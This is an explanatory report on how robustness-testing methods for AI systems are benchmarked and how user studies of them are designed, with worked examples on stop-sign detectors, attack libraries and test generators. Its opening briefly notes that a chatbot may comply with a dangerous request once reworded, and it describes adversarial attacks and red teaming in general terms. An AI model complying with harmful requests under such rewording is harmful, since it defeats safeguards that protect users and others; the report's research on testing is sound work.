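# Whether robustness-testing methods for AI systems are effective and usable, and how user studies can assess them

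## What is robustness testing, and what would make a method effective and usable?

Robustness testing is the branch of AI evaluation that looks for inputs and operating conditions under which a system stops behaving acceptably. An image classifier that scores well on ordinary photographs may fail on blurred ones, and a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may comply once the user rewords it. Researchers have built many methods for finding such cases, from fixed collections of difficult inputs to programs that generate new ones. They mostly compare these methods by computed measures, such as the number of failures each one finds. But people also have to set up a method, distinguish real findings from artefacts of the method, and act on the real ones. User studies can assess whether people manage this, but such studies are scarce. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022)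 noted that human-centred work is largely absent from the field.

### A claim with four parts

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. The main difficulty is specifying those changes. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, treat robustness as a claim that specifies a system, its expected behaviour, the condition that changes, and an acceptance criterion. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when test images contain random noise of a stated severity.

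Suppose that a carmaker wants to claim that its stop-sign detector keeps a stated accuracy in snow. The system could be the neural network alone, or the network plus the camera and the software that follows a sign from frame to frame. "Accuracy" could mean recall, the share of real stop signs that the detector finds, or precision, the share of its reports that are real signs. Improving one often worsens the other. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) advise choosing between them by the harm each kind of error does. A filter that picks out safe videos for children needs precision, while a shop looking for thieves may accept more false alarms to get higher recall. For stop signs, recall seems more important. "Snow" is vague too, since flakes in the air, a crust on the face of the sign and a white background are different changes. The criterion might then be a recall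 of at least 95% at 50 metres (an invented figure). Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in high-risk systems but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, gives neither metrics nor thresholds.

Published results on snow differ widely depending on how the researchers fill in these parts. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and ran them on snowy ones. The detectors lost 16–24% of their clear-weather score (a mean over object types that combines precision and recall). The loss ranged from almost nothing for cars to 45–66% for buses, though the bus figures are rough because the snowy images contain only 68 buses. The clear and snowy scenes also come from separate datasets, so they differ in more than the weather. None of the objects were stop signs.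 *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the opposite effect for traffic signs, with a system that missed 0.27% of them in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. That system combines detections over many frames, so its miss ratio is hardly comparable with a score for single images.

The acceptance criterion can change which model does better, even on the same data. In the snow test of Mahin and colleagues, the older detector Faster R-CNN lost 16% of its clear-weather score, while the newer YOLO11m lost 24%. YOLO11m still scored higher in snow, about 0.52 against 0.47, because its clear-weather score was higher. So Faster R-CNN does better on relative loss and YOLO11m on absolute performance.

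Philosophers of science have given the same idea a formal shape. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a target $T$ that should stay stable, a modifier $M$ that changes, a domain $D_M$ of changes that count, and a tolerance $\alpha_T$:

$$d_T\big(T,\; T|_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

Here $d_T$ measures how much the target changes when the modifier has the value $m$. In the example, $T$ is recall on stop signs, $M$ is snowfall, $D_M$ is the range from flurries to snow the carmaker considers undrivable, and $\alpha_T$ is the loss of recall the carmaker will accept. Because the claim must hold "for all" values in the domain, a single snowfall level that causes a loss greater than $\alpha_T$ refutes it, while passed tests only support it, since nobody can test every value. An earlier survey, *Machine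 Learning Testing* (2019), instead defined robustness as a quantity, the difference between a system's correctness with and without the disturbance. That is easier to report, but a reader still has to know how large a difference is acceptable.

### Adversarial and natural changes

An adversarial change is one that someone designs to make an AI system err. A natural change arises from the surroundings, such as weather, poor light, a worn sensor or a new group of patients. Tocchetti and colleagues mention an example of each from Tesla cars, whose software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light (natural) and made errors because of stickers that security researchers had put on the road (adversarial).

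The two kinds of change call for different searches. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) uses the common formulation of an adversarial example: given an input $x$ and a classifier $f$, find the closest input $x'$ that gets a different answer,

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. A tester who works this way also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. With the network's internal weights in hand, an attacker can search far more directly than with nothing but its answers.

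The paper argues that such examples are insufficient for judging robustness to natural changes, and the formula shows why. The closest error may be an image that snowfall would never produce. A detector may also resist every tiny change to the image and still miss a sign covered in thick snow, which is a large change in pixels. An attack result is therefore poor evidence for the carmaker's claim, though it would be the right evidence for a claim about robustness to stickers placed by vandals.

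### The families of methods

Corruption and shift test sets are fixed collections of difficult inputs. For a corruption set such as ImageNet-C, a program adds noise, blur or frost to ordinary photographs at several levels of severity. A shift set contains inputs recorded under new conditions, like the snowy scenes above. The tester runs the system on the set and gets a score.

Attack libraries are software packages of adversarial attacks. The tester chooses an attack, the largest change it may make to an input, and the number of attempts. The library then returns altered inputs that the system gets wrong.

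Test-input generators search for new inputs that cause errors, most often in image classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) groups them by what they alter. Some, like DeepXplore, change pixels directly, by darkening an image or covering a patch of it. Others, like Sinvad, slightly change the compact code from which a generative model generates an image, and can produce images quite different from any existing one. DeepJanus alters a model of the object itself. For a handwritten digit, it converts the image into a vector drawing, moves the control points and renders the digit again.

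People also write behavioural tests by hand, much as programmers write tests for ordinary software. Each test pairs an input, or a template for many inputs, with the expected behaviour. For example, a test of a program that rates the tone of film reviews might swap one actor's name for another and check that the rating stays the same.

Error-grouping algorithms start from failures the tester already has and look for what those failures have in common. A failure is a single case where the system doesn't behave as expected. A bug is a describable group of inputs on which the system fails unusually often, such as "stop signs half hidden by a branch".

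In interactive search tools, the software suggests inputs, often with a language model's help. The tester keeps the revealing ones, and the software then suggests more like them.

Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for harmful or unwanted behaviour, by hand or with automated tools. Much of it now focuses on generative models, whose free-form output rarely has one right answer to check against.

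### One tester at work

An engineer deciding whether the stop-sign detector is fit for a winter release first chooses which image changes to test, and a checklist helps. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) started from CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of computer-vision hazards, and kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries they judged relevant to single images. They compared these with 50 ready-made image transformations, found that 45 corresponded to a hazard, and narrowed the list to eight, including frost. They had reasons for each cut, but the cuts still depended on human judgment, and a tester in Arizona would make different ones.

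Then she configures the tool, which mainly means deciding how severe the changes may get. Hu and colleagues base this limit on human performance. They asked about 2,000 participants to recognise cars in altered images and used the results to estimate how much alteration people tolerate. Their scale for visual change runs from 0, for a change that people cannot see or that improves the image, towards 1 as the image loses visual information. For frost, human accuracy held up to 0.84, so they require a vision system to do no worse on frosted images up to that point than on the originals. This is a sensible way to set a number that testers otherwise guess. It has limits for our engineer, because the participants looked for cars in still images, and because the requirement does not cover changes that make people fail too, where a carmaker may still want the detector to work.

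The tester's third job is to judge the test inputs, and this is where tools rely on people most. Conventional software can reject invalid inputs, but a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input as one to which a person who knows the domain can confidently assign a label from that domain. A valid input can be unrealistic, since a garishly recoloured dog is still recognisable as a dog. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise says that test inputs should be recognisable to human practitioners.

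A valid input can still be a bad test if it is given the wrong label. If a generator gradually changes a stop sign into a readable give-way sign, anybody can label the result, but "stop" is no longer correct. Generators usually rely on label preservation, meaning that a changed input has the same correct answer as the original, because it gives them a test oracle, a rule or judge that decides whether an output is correct. With thousands of new images and no one to label them, the simplest oracle is to reuse the starting image's label and keep the changes small. When the correct label does change, the tool can count a detector's correct answer as a failure. Automated validators check whether an image resembles the training data, which does not catch this error, so *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left them out and relied on 364 human judges.

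With the bad inputs gone, she has to interpret the remaining failures, and real data can mislead her as easily as synthetic data. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors that find cars with LiDAR, a laser scanner, and found that detection improved as the snow got heavier. Filtering the falling flakes out of the data raised scores by 6.72% on average on the snowier of their two datasets, so the flakes did harm detection, but the upward trend remained. The best predictors of whether a detector found a car were the car's distance and the number of laser points that landed on it. Cars in heavy snow returned more points, possibly because settled snow enlarges their surface and scatters the laser light more evenly. An engineer who saw only the upward trend might have concluded that snow is good for LiDAR. The traffic-sign result above may be misleading for a similar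 reason. Its paper attributes the system's good performance in cities to slower driving, which keeps each sign in view for more frames, and people also slow down in snow.

Last, the engineer decides what to fix. Freiesleben and Grote separate testing robustness from improving it, and this decision comes between the two. In their medical example, a model that reads X-rays does badly on images from unfamiliar machines, and the remedy is to retrain it on images with altered backgrounds. Our engineer could collect snowy training images, add a sensor, switch the function off in a blizzard, or narrow the claim. She can't choose among these from ten thousand unexplained failures, so she needs the failures summarized as a bug, such as "signs with snow on the upper half", and an idea of how common it is on the road.

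### Effective, efficient, satisfactory

The usual terms for judging such work come from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), which defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". For the engineer, accuracy would be the share of her reported bugs that are real and correctly described, and completeness would be the share of the detector's bugs that she found. Efficiency relates resources to results, for example hours or computing costs per confirmed bug. Satisfaction is how far her physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the tool meet her needs and expectations.

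Usability in this sense is an outcome of use, so it depends on the user and the task as well as the tool. The same attack library can be highly usable for a security researcher and nearly useless for someone who has a week to sign off a release.

ISO also counts effectiveness as a component of usability, but AI papers tend to treat the two separately. Riccio and Tonella, for example, use automated means to compare the "effectiveness" of generators, measuring the share of generated inputs that pass a validator, with no testers involved. "Usability" then covers only what a questionnaire about ease of use measures. Under ISO's definition, a pleasant tool has poor usability if testers who use it find no real problems, and the usability of a generator with an excellent validity score is unknown until someone has tried to use it. Using both terms is harmless as long as "effectiveness" refers to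 what testers achieve.

The word "user" also needs care, because ISO applies it both to people who operate a system and to people who use its output. Studies of testing methods involve people in three ways. In some, participants operate the tool. Only these studies can directly measure whether testers find more bugs or finish sooner with it. In others, participants judge the tool's output, as when Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to label generated images. Such labels are evidence of whether the reported failures are genuine, but not of how hard the generator was to configure. In a third group, practitioners report on their own practice in interviews or surveys, like the 128 who rated Owotogbe and colleagues' requirements for robustness audits. These reports can identify obstacles that laboratory tasks don't include, such as a missing budget, but a practitioner's belief that a tool would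 help is weak evidence that it does.

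## What do technical benchmarks of testing methods measure, and what do they miss?

In a technical benchmark, researchers run a testing method on a few models and a program scores the output, so no tester has to use the method or look at what it found. Benchmarks usually score attack libraries by attack success rate or its complement, robust accuracy. They often score test-input generators by coverage, and error-grouping algorithms by how well they recover groups of errors that the researchers already knew about. These scores are informative, but they mostly don't show whether testers who use a method find and fix more bugs.

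### The usual measures

Suppose an attack $a$ runs on every input $x$ in a test set $\mathcal{D}$, and $d_x$ is the size of the smallest change with which it made the model err. The attack success rate at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs for which this change stays within the budget:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}(d_x \le \varepsilon)$$

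The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is $\rho_a(\varepsilon) = 1 - \mathrm{ASR}_a(\varepsilon)$. If the model gets an unaltered input wrong, $d_x$ is 0 and the input counts as a successful attack at every budget, so $\rho_a(0)$ is the model's ordinary accuracy.

Here is an invented example with two attacks and five photographs of stop signs. Each number is the largest change to any pixel, in brightness levels out of 255.

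| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Attack B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With a budget of 2, attack A succeeds on three photographs (60%) and B on one (20%). With a budget of 4, A stays at 60% and B rises to 80%. Because the budget can change which attack looks stronger, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), warn against drawing general conclusions from a success rate at a single budget. The example also shows that robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. At a budget of 4, the same model has a robust accuracy of 40% against A and 20% against B, and a better attack might lower it further.

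Neuron coverage, which came into use with the generator DeepXplore, copies an idea from ordinary software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. For a test set $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\; \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

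If a network has five neurons, and one test image activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 while another activates 2, 3 and 4, coverage is 4/5, or 80%. The rationale for the measure is that a test set can't reveal an error that depends on a neuron it never activates. But the formula doesn't include the correct answers, so coverage is 80% whether or not the network classified both images correctly. A patch of random noise that activates neuron 5 would raise coverage to 100%, even though no person could label it.

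Error-grouping algorithms need a different kind of score, because real systems don't come with a list of their bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) describe the same difficulty in ordinary software, where the full set of faults is usually unknowable and researchers therefore plant artificial ones. For a classifier, they might train a model that fails on stop signs behind branches and check whether the algorithm reports that group. If $G$ is the planted group and $\hat{G}$ the reported one, then

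$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap \hat{G}|}{|\hat{G}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap \hat{G}|}{|G|}$$

Suppose the planted group has 50 images and the algorithm reports 40, of which 30 belong to the group. Precision is 75% (30 of 40) and recall is 60% (30 of 50). If the benchmark requires at least 50% of each, this group counts as recovered, and an algorithm that recovers seven of ten planted groups scores 70%. The score doesn't measure whether a tester who looks at those 40 images would think of branches. Researchers can also only plant groups they can think of and describe, so these groups may be easier to recover than the bugs that testers most need help with.

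### What a careful comparison of attacks establishes

New attacks tend to beat their predecessors in the papers that introduce them, partly because researchers choose their own models, budgets and computing limits for each paper. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built *AttackBench* to compare attacks under the same conditions. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. All 20 attacks use a model's gradients, which show which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The researchers ran every implementation against five models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and the better ones against four models for the larger ImageNet images. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. The software counted the passes and kept the smallest successful change, even if the attack had moved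 on to a worse one.

To avoid choosing a single budget, the benchmark compares whole curves of robust accuracy. For each image it takes the smallest change that any attack found, which gives a combined best attack with robust accuracy $\rho_*$. An attack's optimality on one model is then

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

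where $\rho$ is the model's ordinary accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack defeats the model on every image. An attack scores 1 if it always matches the combined attack and 0 if it finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$. In the stop-sign example, $\varepsilon_0$ is 6 and $\rho$ is 0.8, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 4.8. The area under each curve equals the mean of that attack's row in the table, with values above 6 cut to 6. That makes 3.0 for A, 3.4 for B and 2.6 for the combined attack. A therefore scores 1.8/2.2, or 0.82, and B scores 1.4/2.2, or 0.64. A is better over the whole range although it loses at a budget of 4.

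The most useful finding for testers is that versions of the same attack can perform very differently. On CIFAR-10, with the size of a change measured as the sum of all pixel changes, the APGD attack reached an average optimality of 90.9% in its inventors' code but about 26% in the ART library. With no limit on the size of the change, their success rates were 100% and 98.8%, so success rate barely showed the difference. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting in ART, which starts the attack from five random points instead of one and so uses up the allowed passes before the attack has tried smaller changes. On ImageNet, with Euclidean distance, the inventors' code scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% for the version in another library, AdvLib, which uses a different loss function by default. The team also found five programming errors, some of which crash an attack.

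An engineer who relied on the poor version would overestimate how large a change her model can withstand. No user study would have exposed this as clearly, because ART's output looks normal. The results hold for gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, and the scores are relative to the best attack in the collection, so adding a stronger attack could lower all of them. The benchmark also runs nearly every attack with its default settings, so it can't show how many testers would have noticed the five restarts and changed them.

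### From reported failures to fixes

A reported failure is only worth something to the carmaker if it leads to a better detector. Suppose a tool reports $N$ failures. A share $v$ are valid inputs with the right label, the tester understands a share $u$ of those, and she correctly fixes a share $a$ of the ones she understands. If every failure has its own cause, the number of correct fixes is

$$F = N \times v \times u \times a$$

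The figures in this table are invented.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 100 | 40 |
| Valid and correctly labelled | 50 (50%) | 36 (90%) |
| Understood | 20 (40% of those) | 27 (75% of those) |
| Correctly fixed | 10 (50% of those) | 18 (67% of those) |

A benchmark that counts failures ranks tool A far ahead, yet tool B produces almost twice as many fixes. At six minutes per report, the tester also spends only four hours on B's output, compared with ten on A's. In an eight-hour day she gets through only 80 of A's reports, which at the same rates yields eight fixes. If a new version of tool A reported 200 failures, its benchmark score would double, but she would still get only eight fixes from a day's work.

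Real tools could differ less than this, or in the other direction. The benchmark supplies $N$ but only sometimes an estimate of $v$, since people reject some generated inputs that automatic checks accept. The values of $u$ and $a$ depend on the tester, her tools and her deadline, so researchers have to observe people to learn them. In practice, many failures also share one cause, which favours tools that group failures over tools that only accumulate them.

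### How much robustness research involves people

Tocchetti and colleagues looked for such observations in 2022 and found few. They ran 156 keyword queries on four publication databases, reduced the results to about 35,800 distinct papers from the preceding ten years, analysed 560 of them and summarised 380. Their search terms included "human-in-the-loop" and "human knowledge", so the choice of terms alone doesn't explain why they found so little human-centred work. They describe earlier work as mostly centred on algorithms, and call for research on how practitioners handle robustness now and for tools that support them. Without that research, it is hard to know what stops practitioners from using existing methods.

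Their selection may make the gap look somewhat wider than it was. They dropped papers that required expertise in a particular field, such as health care, so they could have excluded a study in which radiologists test a diagnostic model. They may also have missed papers that use terms like "debugging" or "behavioural testing" and never mention robustness.

Researchers have since filled part of the gap, mostly with studies in which people judge outputs or answer questions. People judged images for the 2024 benchmark of generative models, and Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed practitioners, but neither group used a tool to search for failures. In other studies participants do the testing themselves, mainly with interactive search tools or by red teaming language models. Attack libraries, which have the most developed technical benchmarks, seem to have been studied this way the least.

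### The precedent from software testing

Software engineering researchers also rarely studied how well their tools worked for people, but some later ran experiments to find out. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey of 5,453 software-engineering articles, of which 1.9% included a controlled study with human participants. The paper's own study is of EvoSuite, a program that writes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call part of a program and check the result. EvoSuite searches for tests that execute as many branches of the code as possible, and it does this well. But it has no specification of what the code should do, so each test expects whatever the code currently returns. If a faulty class for fractions adds 1/2 and 1/3 and returns 2/5, EvoSuite may write a test that expects 2/5. The test then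 passes, and a person has to notice that the answer should be 5/6.

In the initial experiment, 49 people, mostly computer-science students, each tested one Java class, either by hand or starting from EvoSuite's tests. In a replication, 48 other students each tested two classes, one by each method. They had an hour per class and the written documentation of its intended behaviour. The researchers had planted five faults in each class and did not say how many there were. A fault counted as found if the participant's final tests included one that passed on the correct class and failed on the faulty one. The replication gave these averages:

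| Class | Statement coverage, EvoSuite | Statement coverage, by hand | Faults found, EvoSuite | Faults found, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 92% | 36% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Rational | 98% | 92% | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| DocType | 86% | 39% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| ArrayIntList | 80% | 64% | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Coverage rose for every class, but it rose most for Option and DocType, where EvoSuite users found slightly fewer faults, so the table doesn't support treating a gain in coverage as a gain in faults found. None of the differences in faults found is statistically significant, but with 12 people per cell, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A modest benefit remains possible, since EvoSuite users found an average of 0.96 faults over all four classes, compared with 0.71 for people testing by hand.

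In the initial experiment, EvoSuite's tests for Option could have revealed an average of 3.0 of the five faults if participants had corrected the wrong expectations in them, but participants found an average of only 0.38. Their final test suites still contained 8.5 tests that contradicted the correct behaviour of the class, compared with 1.2 for people who worked by hand. A configuration error also kept EvoSuite from loading a component that DocType needed, so it wrote many misleading tests for that class, and none of the participants reported the problem.

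Testers may still benefit from such a tool in other ways. In *Automated Unit Test Generation during Software Development*, Rojas, Fraser and Arcuri (2015) had 41 students write a class and its tests together, once with EvoSuite and once without. With EvoSuite, they spent 36% less time on testing and branch coverage rose by 13% on average, but the quality of their code did not clearly change. Participants felt they had produced better tests with the tool but were less certain that their code was correct, and 63% named readability as the main difficulty with generated tests. A coverage benchmark would not have measured the time saved or the readability problem. *TestMap* (2026), a paper on test generation with foundation models, argues that generated tests should also be understandable, useful and easy to integrate into a project.

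Small error rates can also matter more in practice than in a benchmark. *An Experience Report On Applying Software Testing Academic Results In Industry* (2019), by a long-time contributor to EvoSuite, works through an example in which 1% of generated tests fail for no good reason. With about 14 tests per class and 1,000 classes, a first run produces more than 100 useless failing tests, which someone must clean up before the team can add them to its shared build. The report concludes that industry lacks engineering effort and incentives more than it lacks better techniques.

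Many debugging tools rank a program's statements by how suspicious they are, and their developers measured success by how high the faulty statement appeared. This measure assumes that a programmer reads down the list and recognises the fault on sight. Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), gave 34 graduate students two faulty programs, a Tetris game and a library for reading XML files, and compared a ranking tool with ordinary debugging tools. The more experienced participants found the fault faster with the ranking in the easy task but gained nothing in the harder one, where the researchers had expected the tool to help most. Most participants ignored the order of the list and searched it for statements that matched their own guesses about the fault.

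Xia, Bao and colleagues argued in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* that a study with two bugs, an old tool and a group of students was too little evidence for doubting automated debugging. They recruited 36 professionals and used 16 real bugs from four larger projects. Participants took an average of 11 minutes to find and fix a bug when the faulty statement was in the top five of their list, 16 minutes when it was sixth to tenth, and 26 minutes when they had no list. In this study, the proxy, the rank of the faulty statement, did predict how quickly people fixed bugs. However, the lists were simulated and always had the fault in the top ten. The experiment therefore shows how much a good ranking helps professionals, but a technical benchmark is still needed to establish how often real tools produce one.

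None of these participants tested an AI system, so the effect sizes don't carry over to AI testing, but the work is partly similar. EvoSuite users missed most of their faults at the step where they had to decide what the right output was. Testers of image classifiers face the same decision whenever a generator fails to preserve the label. A tester with a list of misclassified images also still has to work out the cause, like a programmer with a list of suspicious statements.

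### Three levels of evaluation

Research on explaining AI decisions offers a way to order these studies. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is. Applied to testing tools, their levels look like this:

| Level | Who does what | Example for a testing tool |
|---|---|---|
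| Application-grounded | Real users do their real task | The carmaker's engineers use the tool before a release, and researchers count the confirmed bugs |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Students search a small classifier for planted bugs for an hour |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a computed proxy stands in for the task | Attack success rate, neuron coverage, recovery of planted groups |

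The EvoSuite experiments belong on the middle level because they used small classes and planted faults. The study by Xia and colleagues comes closer to the top because it used professionals and real bugs, but it falls short because the tool was simulated. Realistic studies cost more and are harder to control because engineers are expensive, no two releases are alike, and nobody knows how many bugs there were to find.

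Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. By that standard, the rank of a faulty statement has some support as a proxy, at least within the top ten. In the EvoSuite experiments, code coverage was a poor proxy for faults found, which is a reason to be wary of neuron coverage until someone runs a comparable test. Attack success rate is more complicated because, for some purposes, it is the quantity of interest rather than a proxy.

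### Questions that need no participants

Computation can determine which attack finds the smallest perturbation, and involving people could only add noise to the answer. Computed comparisons are also easy to repeat and extend. AttackBench stores the curves of old attacks, so it can rank a new one without rerunning them. A user study of 102 implementations, by contrast, would need 1,224 sessions for a single task, assuming 12 people per condition as in the EvoSuite replication.

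A user study is also pointless when a program uses the output. If a company automatically retrains its model on the failures a tool finds, the retrained model's performance is what matters. Nobody needs to understand the failures, though someone may still have to check the labels. A user study is just as unnecessary for a new version of a tool that returns identical results in half the computing time, unless the wait was long enough to change how people work.

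Technical tests should also come before a user study, because there is no point in recruiting engineers to try an attack that crashes or a generator that finds nothing. A computed result can set a ceiling on what participants could achieve, as the 3.0 detectable faults did for Option. Without that figure, Fraser and colleagues could not have told whether EvoSuite's tests were poor or whether people had failed to use them to find the faults.

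## How is a user study of a testing method designed?

Most user studies that compare testing methods are controlled experiments. Some participants use the tool, others use an alternative, and the researchers compare what the two groups find. The design must ensure that any difference in results comes from the tool rather than from differences between people or tasks, or from the researchers' hopes.

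Suppose a research group has built a search tool for testing a classifier that names the traffic sign in a photograph. The tester types a description, such as "stop sign at dusk", and the tool fetches matching photographs and shows how the classifier labelled each one. After the tester marks some wrong labels, the tool suggests further descriptions to try. The group believes these suggestions help testers find more bugs, and plans a study to check.

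### The question and the participants

An experiment needs a question specific enough to test. "Do engineers who work with image classifiers find more real bugs in 40 minutes with the tool's suggestions than without them?" specifies the users, the goal, the time and the comparison, while "Does the tool help?" is too vague. Experiments suit comparative questions like the first. *A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (Ko, LaToza and Burnett, 2013) lists questions that experiments answer badly, such as how people use a tool, how long it takes to learn and which defects it is good for. Researchers often have to answer those by watching people work before they know which comparison is worth making.

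Participants should resemble the tool's intended users in whatever affects the result. For this study, having trained or evaluated an image classifier in the past year is a good criterion, and more relevant than years in the industry. Recruiters should ask about this experience neutrally, since eager volunteers may give whatever answer gets them into the study.

Researchers have long argued about whether students can stand in for professionals. In a review that Ko and colleagues cite, 72% of 113 software-engineering experiments from 1993 to 2002 used only students. Ko and colleagues accept students whose skills match those of the intended users. A master's student who has trained classifiers probably looks for misread traffic signs much as a junior engineer would, but student results would be weak evidence of how engineers decide which bug should delay a release. Students may also want to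 please a professor who built the tool. Researchers can reduce these problems by recruiting outside their own department, recording each participant's experience, and including enough professionals to see whether the effect is at least in the same direction for them. Experience can matter a good deal, as it did in Parnin and Orso's debugging study.

### Baseline, tasks and assignment

The baseline condition determines what a positive result would mean. If the comparison group gets only a folder of photographs and a script that runs the classifier, the tool could do better because of its image search or tidy display, even if its suggestions contribute nothing. Giving the comparison group the same tool without the suggestions isolates their effect. The user study of AdaVision, an interactive search tool for image models, used this kind of baseline. A carmaker considering buying the tool would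 rather see it compared with its engineers' current practice. Running both comparisons requires a third group of participants. Ko and colleagues warn that removing features from software people already know can disorient them, which would put the baseline at a disadvantage. Removing the suggestions from the imagined tool avoids this problem because nobody knows the tool yet.

The group then prepares two traffic-sign classifiers, A and B, for participants to test. Participants are asked to describe every kind of image on which a classifier fails, clearly enough for a colleague to collect more examples. The group should first run a pilot with a few people, because the study can't show a difference between tools if everyone finds all the bugs or nobody finds any. Participants also need training and a practice classifier, or the experiment will mostly measure how fast they learn to use the tool.

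Even with training, 40 minutes is short. Results from such a session may understate the value of a tool that takes practice to use well, and overstate the value of one that runs out of suggestions after an hour. Recording when each participant finds each bug helps a little, because researchers can see whether the count is still rising at the end. Repeated sessions over several weeks work better, as does an interrupted time series, in which researchers measure the same people before they get a tool, while they have it and after it is removed. Such a study takes much longer, and other events at the company can affect the results.

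In a between-subjects design, each participant uses one version of the tool, and chance decides which. Random assignment spreads skill evenly on average, but skill still varies widely within each group and can hide a moderate effect. In a within-subjects design, everyone uses both versions, so each person serves as their own comparison. The trouble is that people learn. Someone who discovers in the first session that snow confuses one classifier will try snow on the other. Counterbalancing spreads this advantage by varying the order and the pairing:

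| Participants | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Suggestions, classifier A | No suggestions, classifier B |
| A quarter | No suggestions, classifier A | Suggestions, classifier B |
| A quarter | Suggestions, classifier B | No suggestions, classifier A |
| A quarter | No suggestions, classifier B | Suggestions, classifier A |

Both versions now come first equally often and are used equally often with each classifier. This counterbalancing does not help when one version teaches people more than the other. If testers carry ideas from the suggestions into a later session without suggestions, the baseline improves and the measured benefit shrinks. The researchers can check for this by analysing only the first sessions, which amount to a between-subjects study with half the data.

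### Blinding, and whose tool it is

Participants can see whether they are getting suggestions, but researchers can still hide which version they hope will win. They should, because participants who know may favor that version. In *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) showed 200 men in Bangalore the same music clip on two identical phones. The interviewer mentioned that one phone used her new video player. Of the men, 103 preferred her phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

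When a foreign researcher interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator, 35 preferred the video clip she claimed as hers and 7 preferred the other, a ratio of 5 to 1. Among students at an elite science institute, who are closer to the participants in a typical tool study, the ratio was still about 2 to 1 (49 against 25). Dell and colleagues then made one clip obviously worse, with about a fifth of the resolution in each direction and half the frame rate. Only 1 student in 50 preferred the worse clip when the interviewer claimed neither, but 10 in 50 did when she claimed it as hers. Among drivers with the foreign interviewer, the number who preferred it rose from 4 to 27.

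These were interviews of two or three minutes about how a video looked, and an engineer who has struggled with a tool for 40 minutes may well be blunter. The interviews measured stated preference, so they aren't evidence that people perform better with the interviewer's product. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) also measured performance. Its 48 participants compared pairs of functionally identical mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots, with one of each pair labelled "new". Up to 77% preferred the "new" version. The label had less effect on performance, though it apparently improved accuracy slightly, since participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

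This is easy to remedy. The group can call the versions "Tool A" and "Tool B", avoid hinting that it built either, and have an outsider run the sessions from a script. It can explain everything to the participants afterwards. Whoever judges the bug reports also mustn't know which version produced them, so someone may have to remove phrases that testers copied from the suggestions and that would reveal the version.

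Blinding is impossible when inventors test their own tool. Ko and colleagues reviewed 345 evaluations of software-engineering tools from 2001 to 2011, and in 62% of them the tool's inventors reported on using it themselves. Inventors know which inputs suit their tool and may overlook its failures. Their reports can show that the tool works for someone, but they are poor evidence that it would help anyone else.

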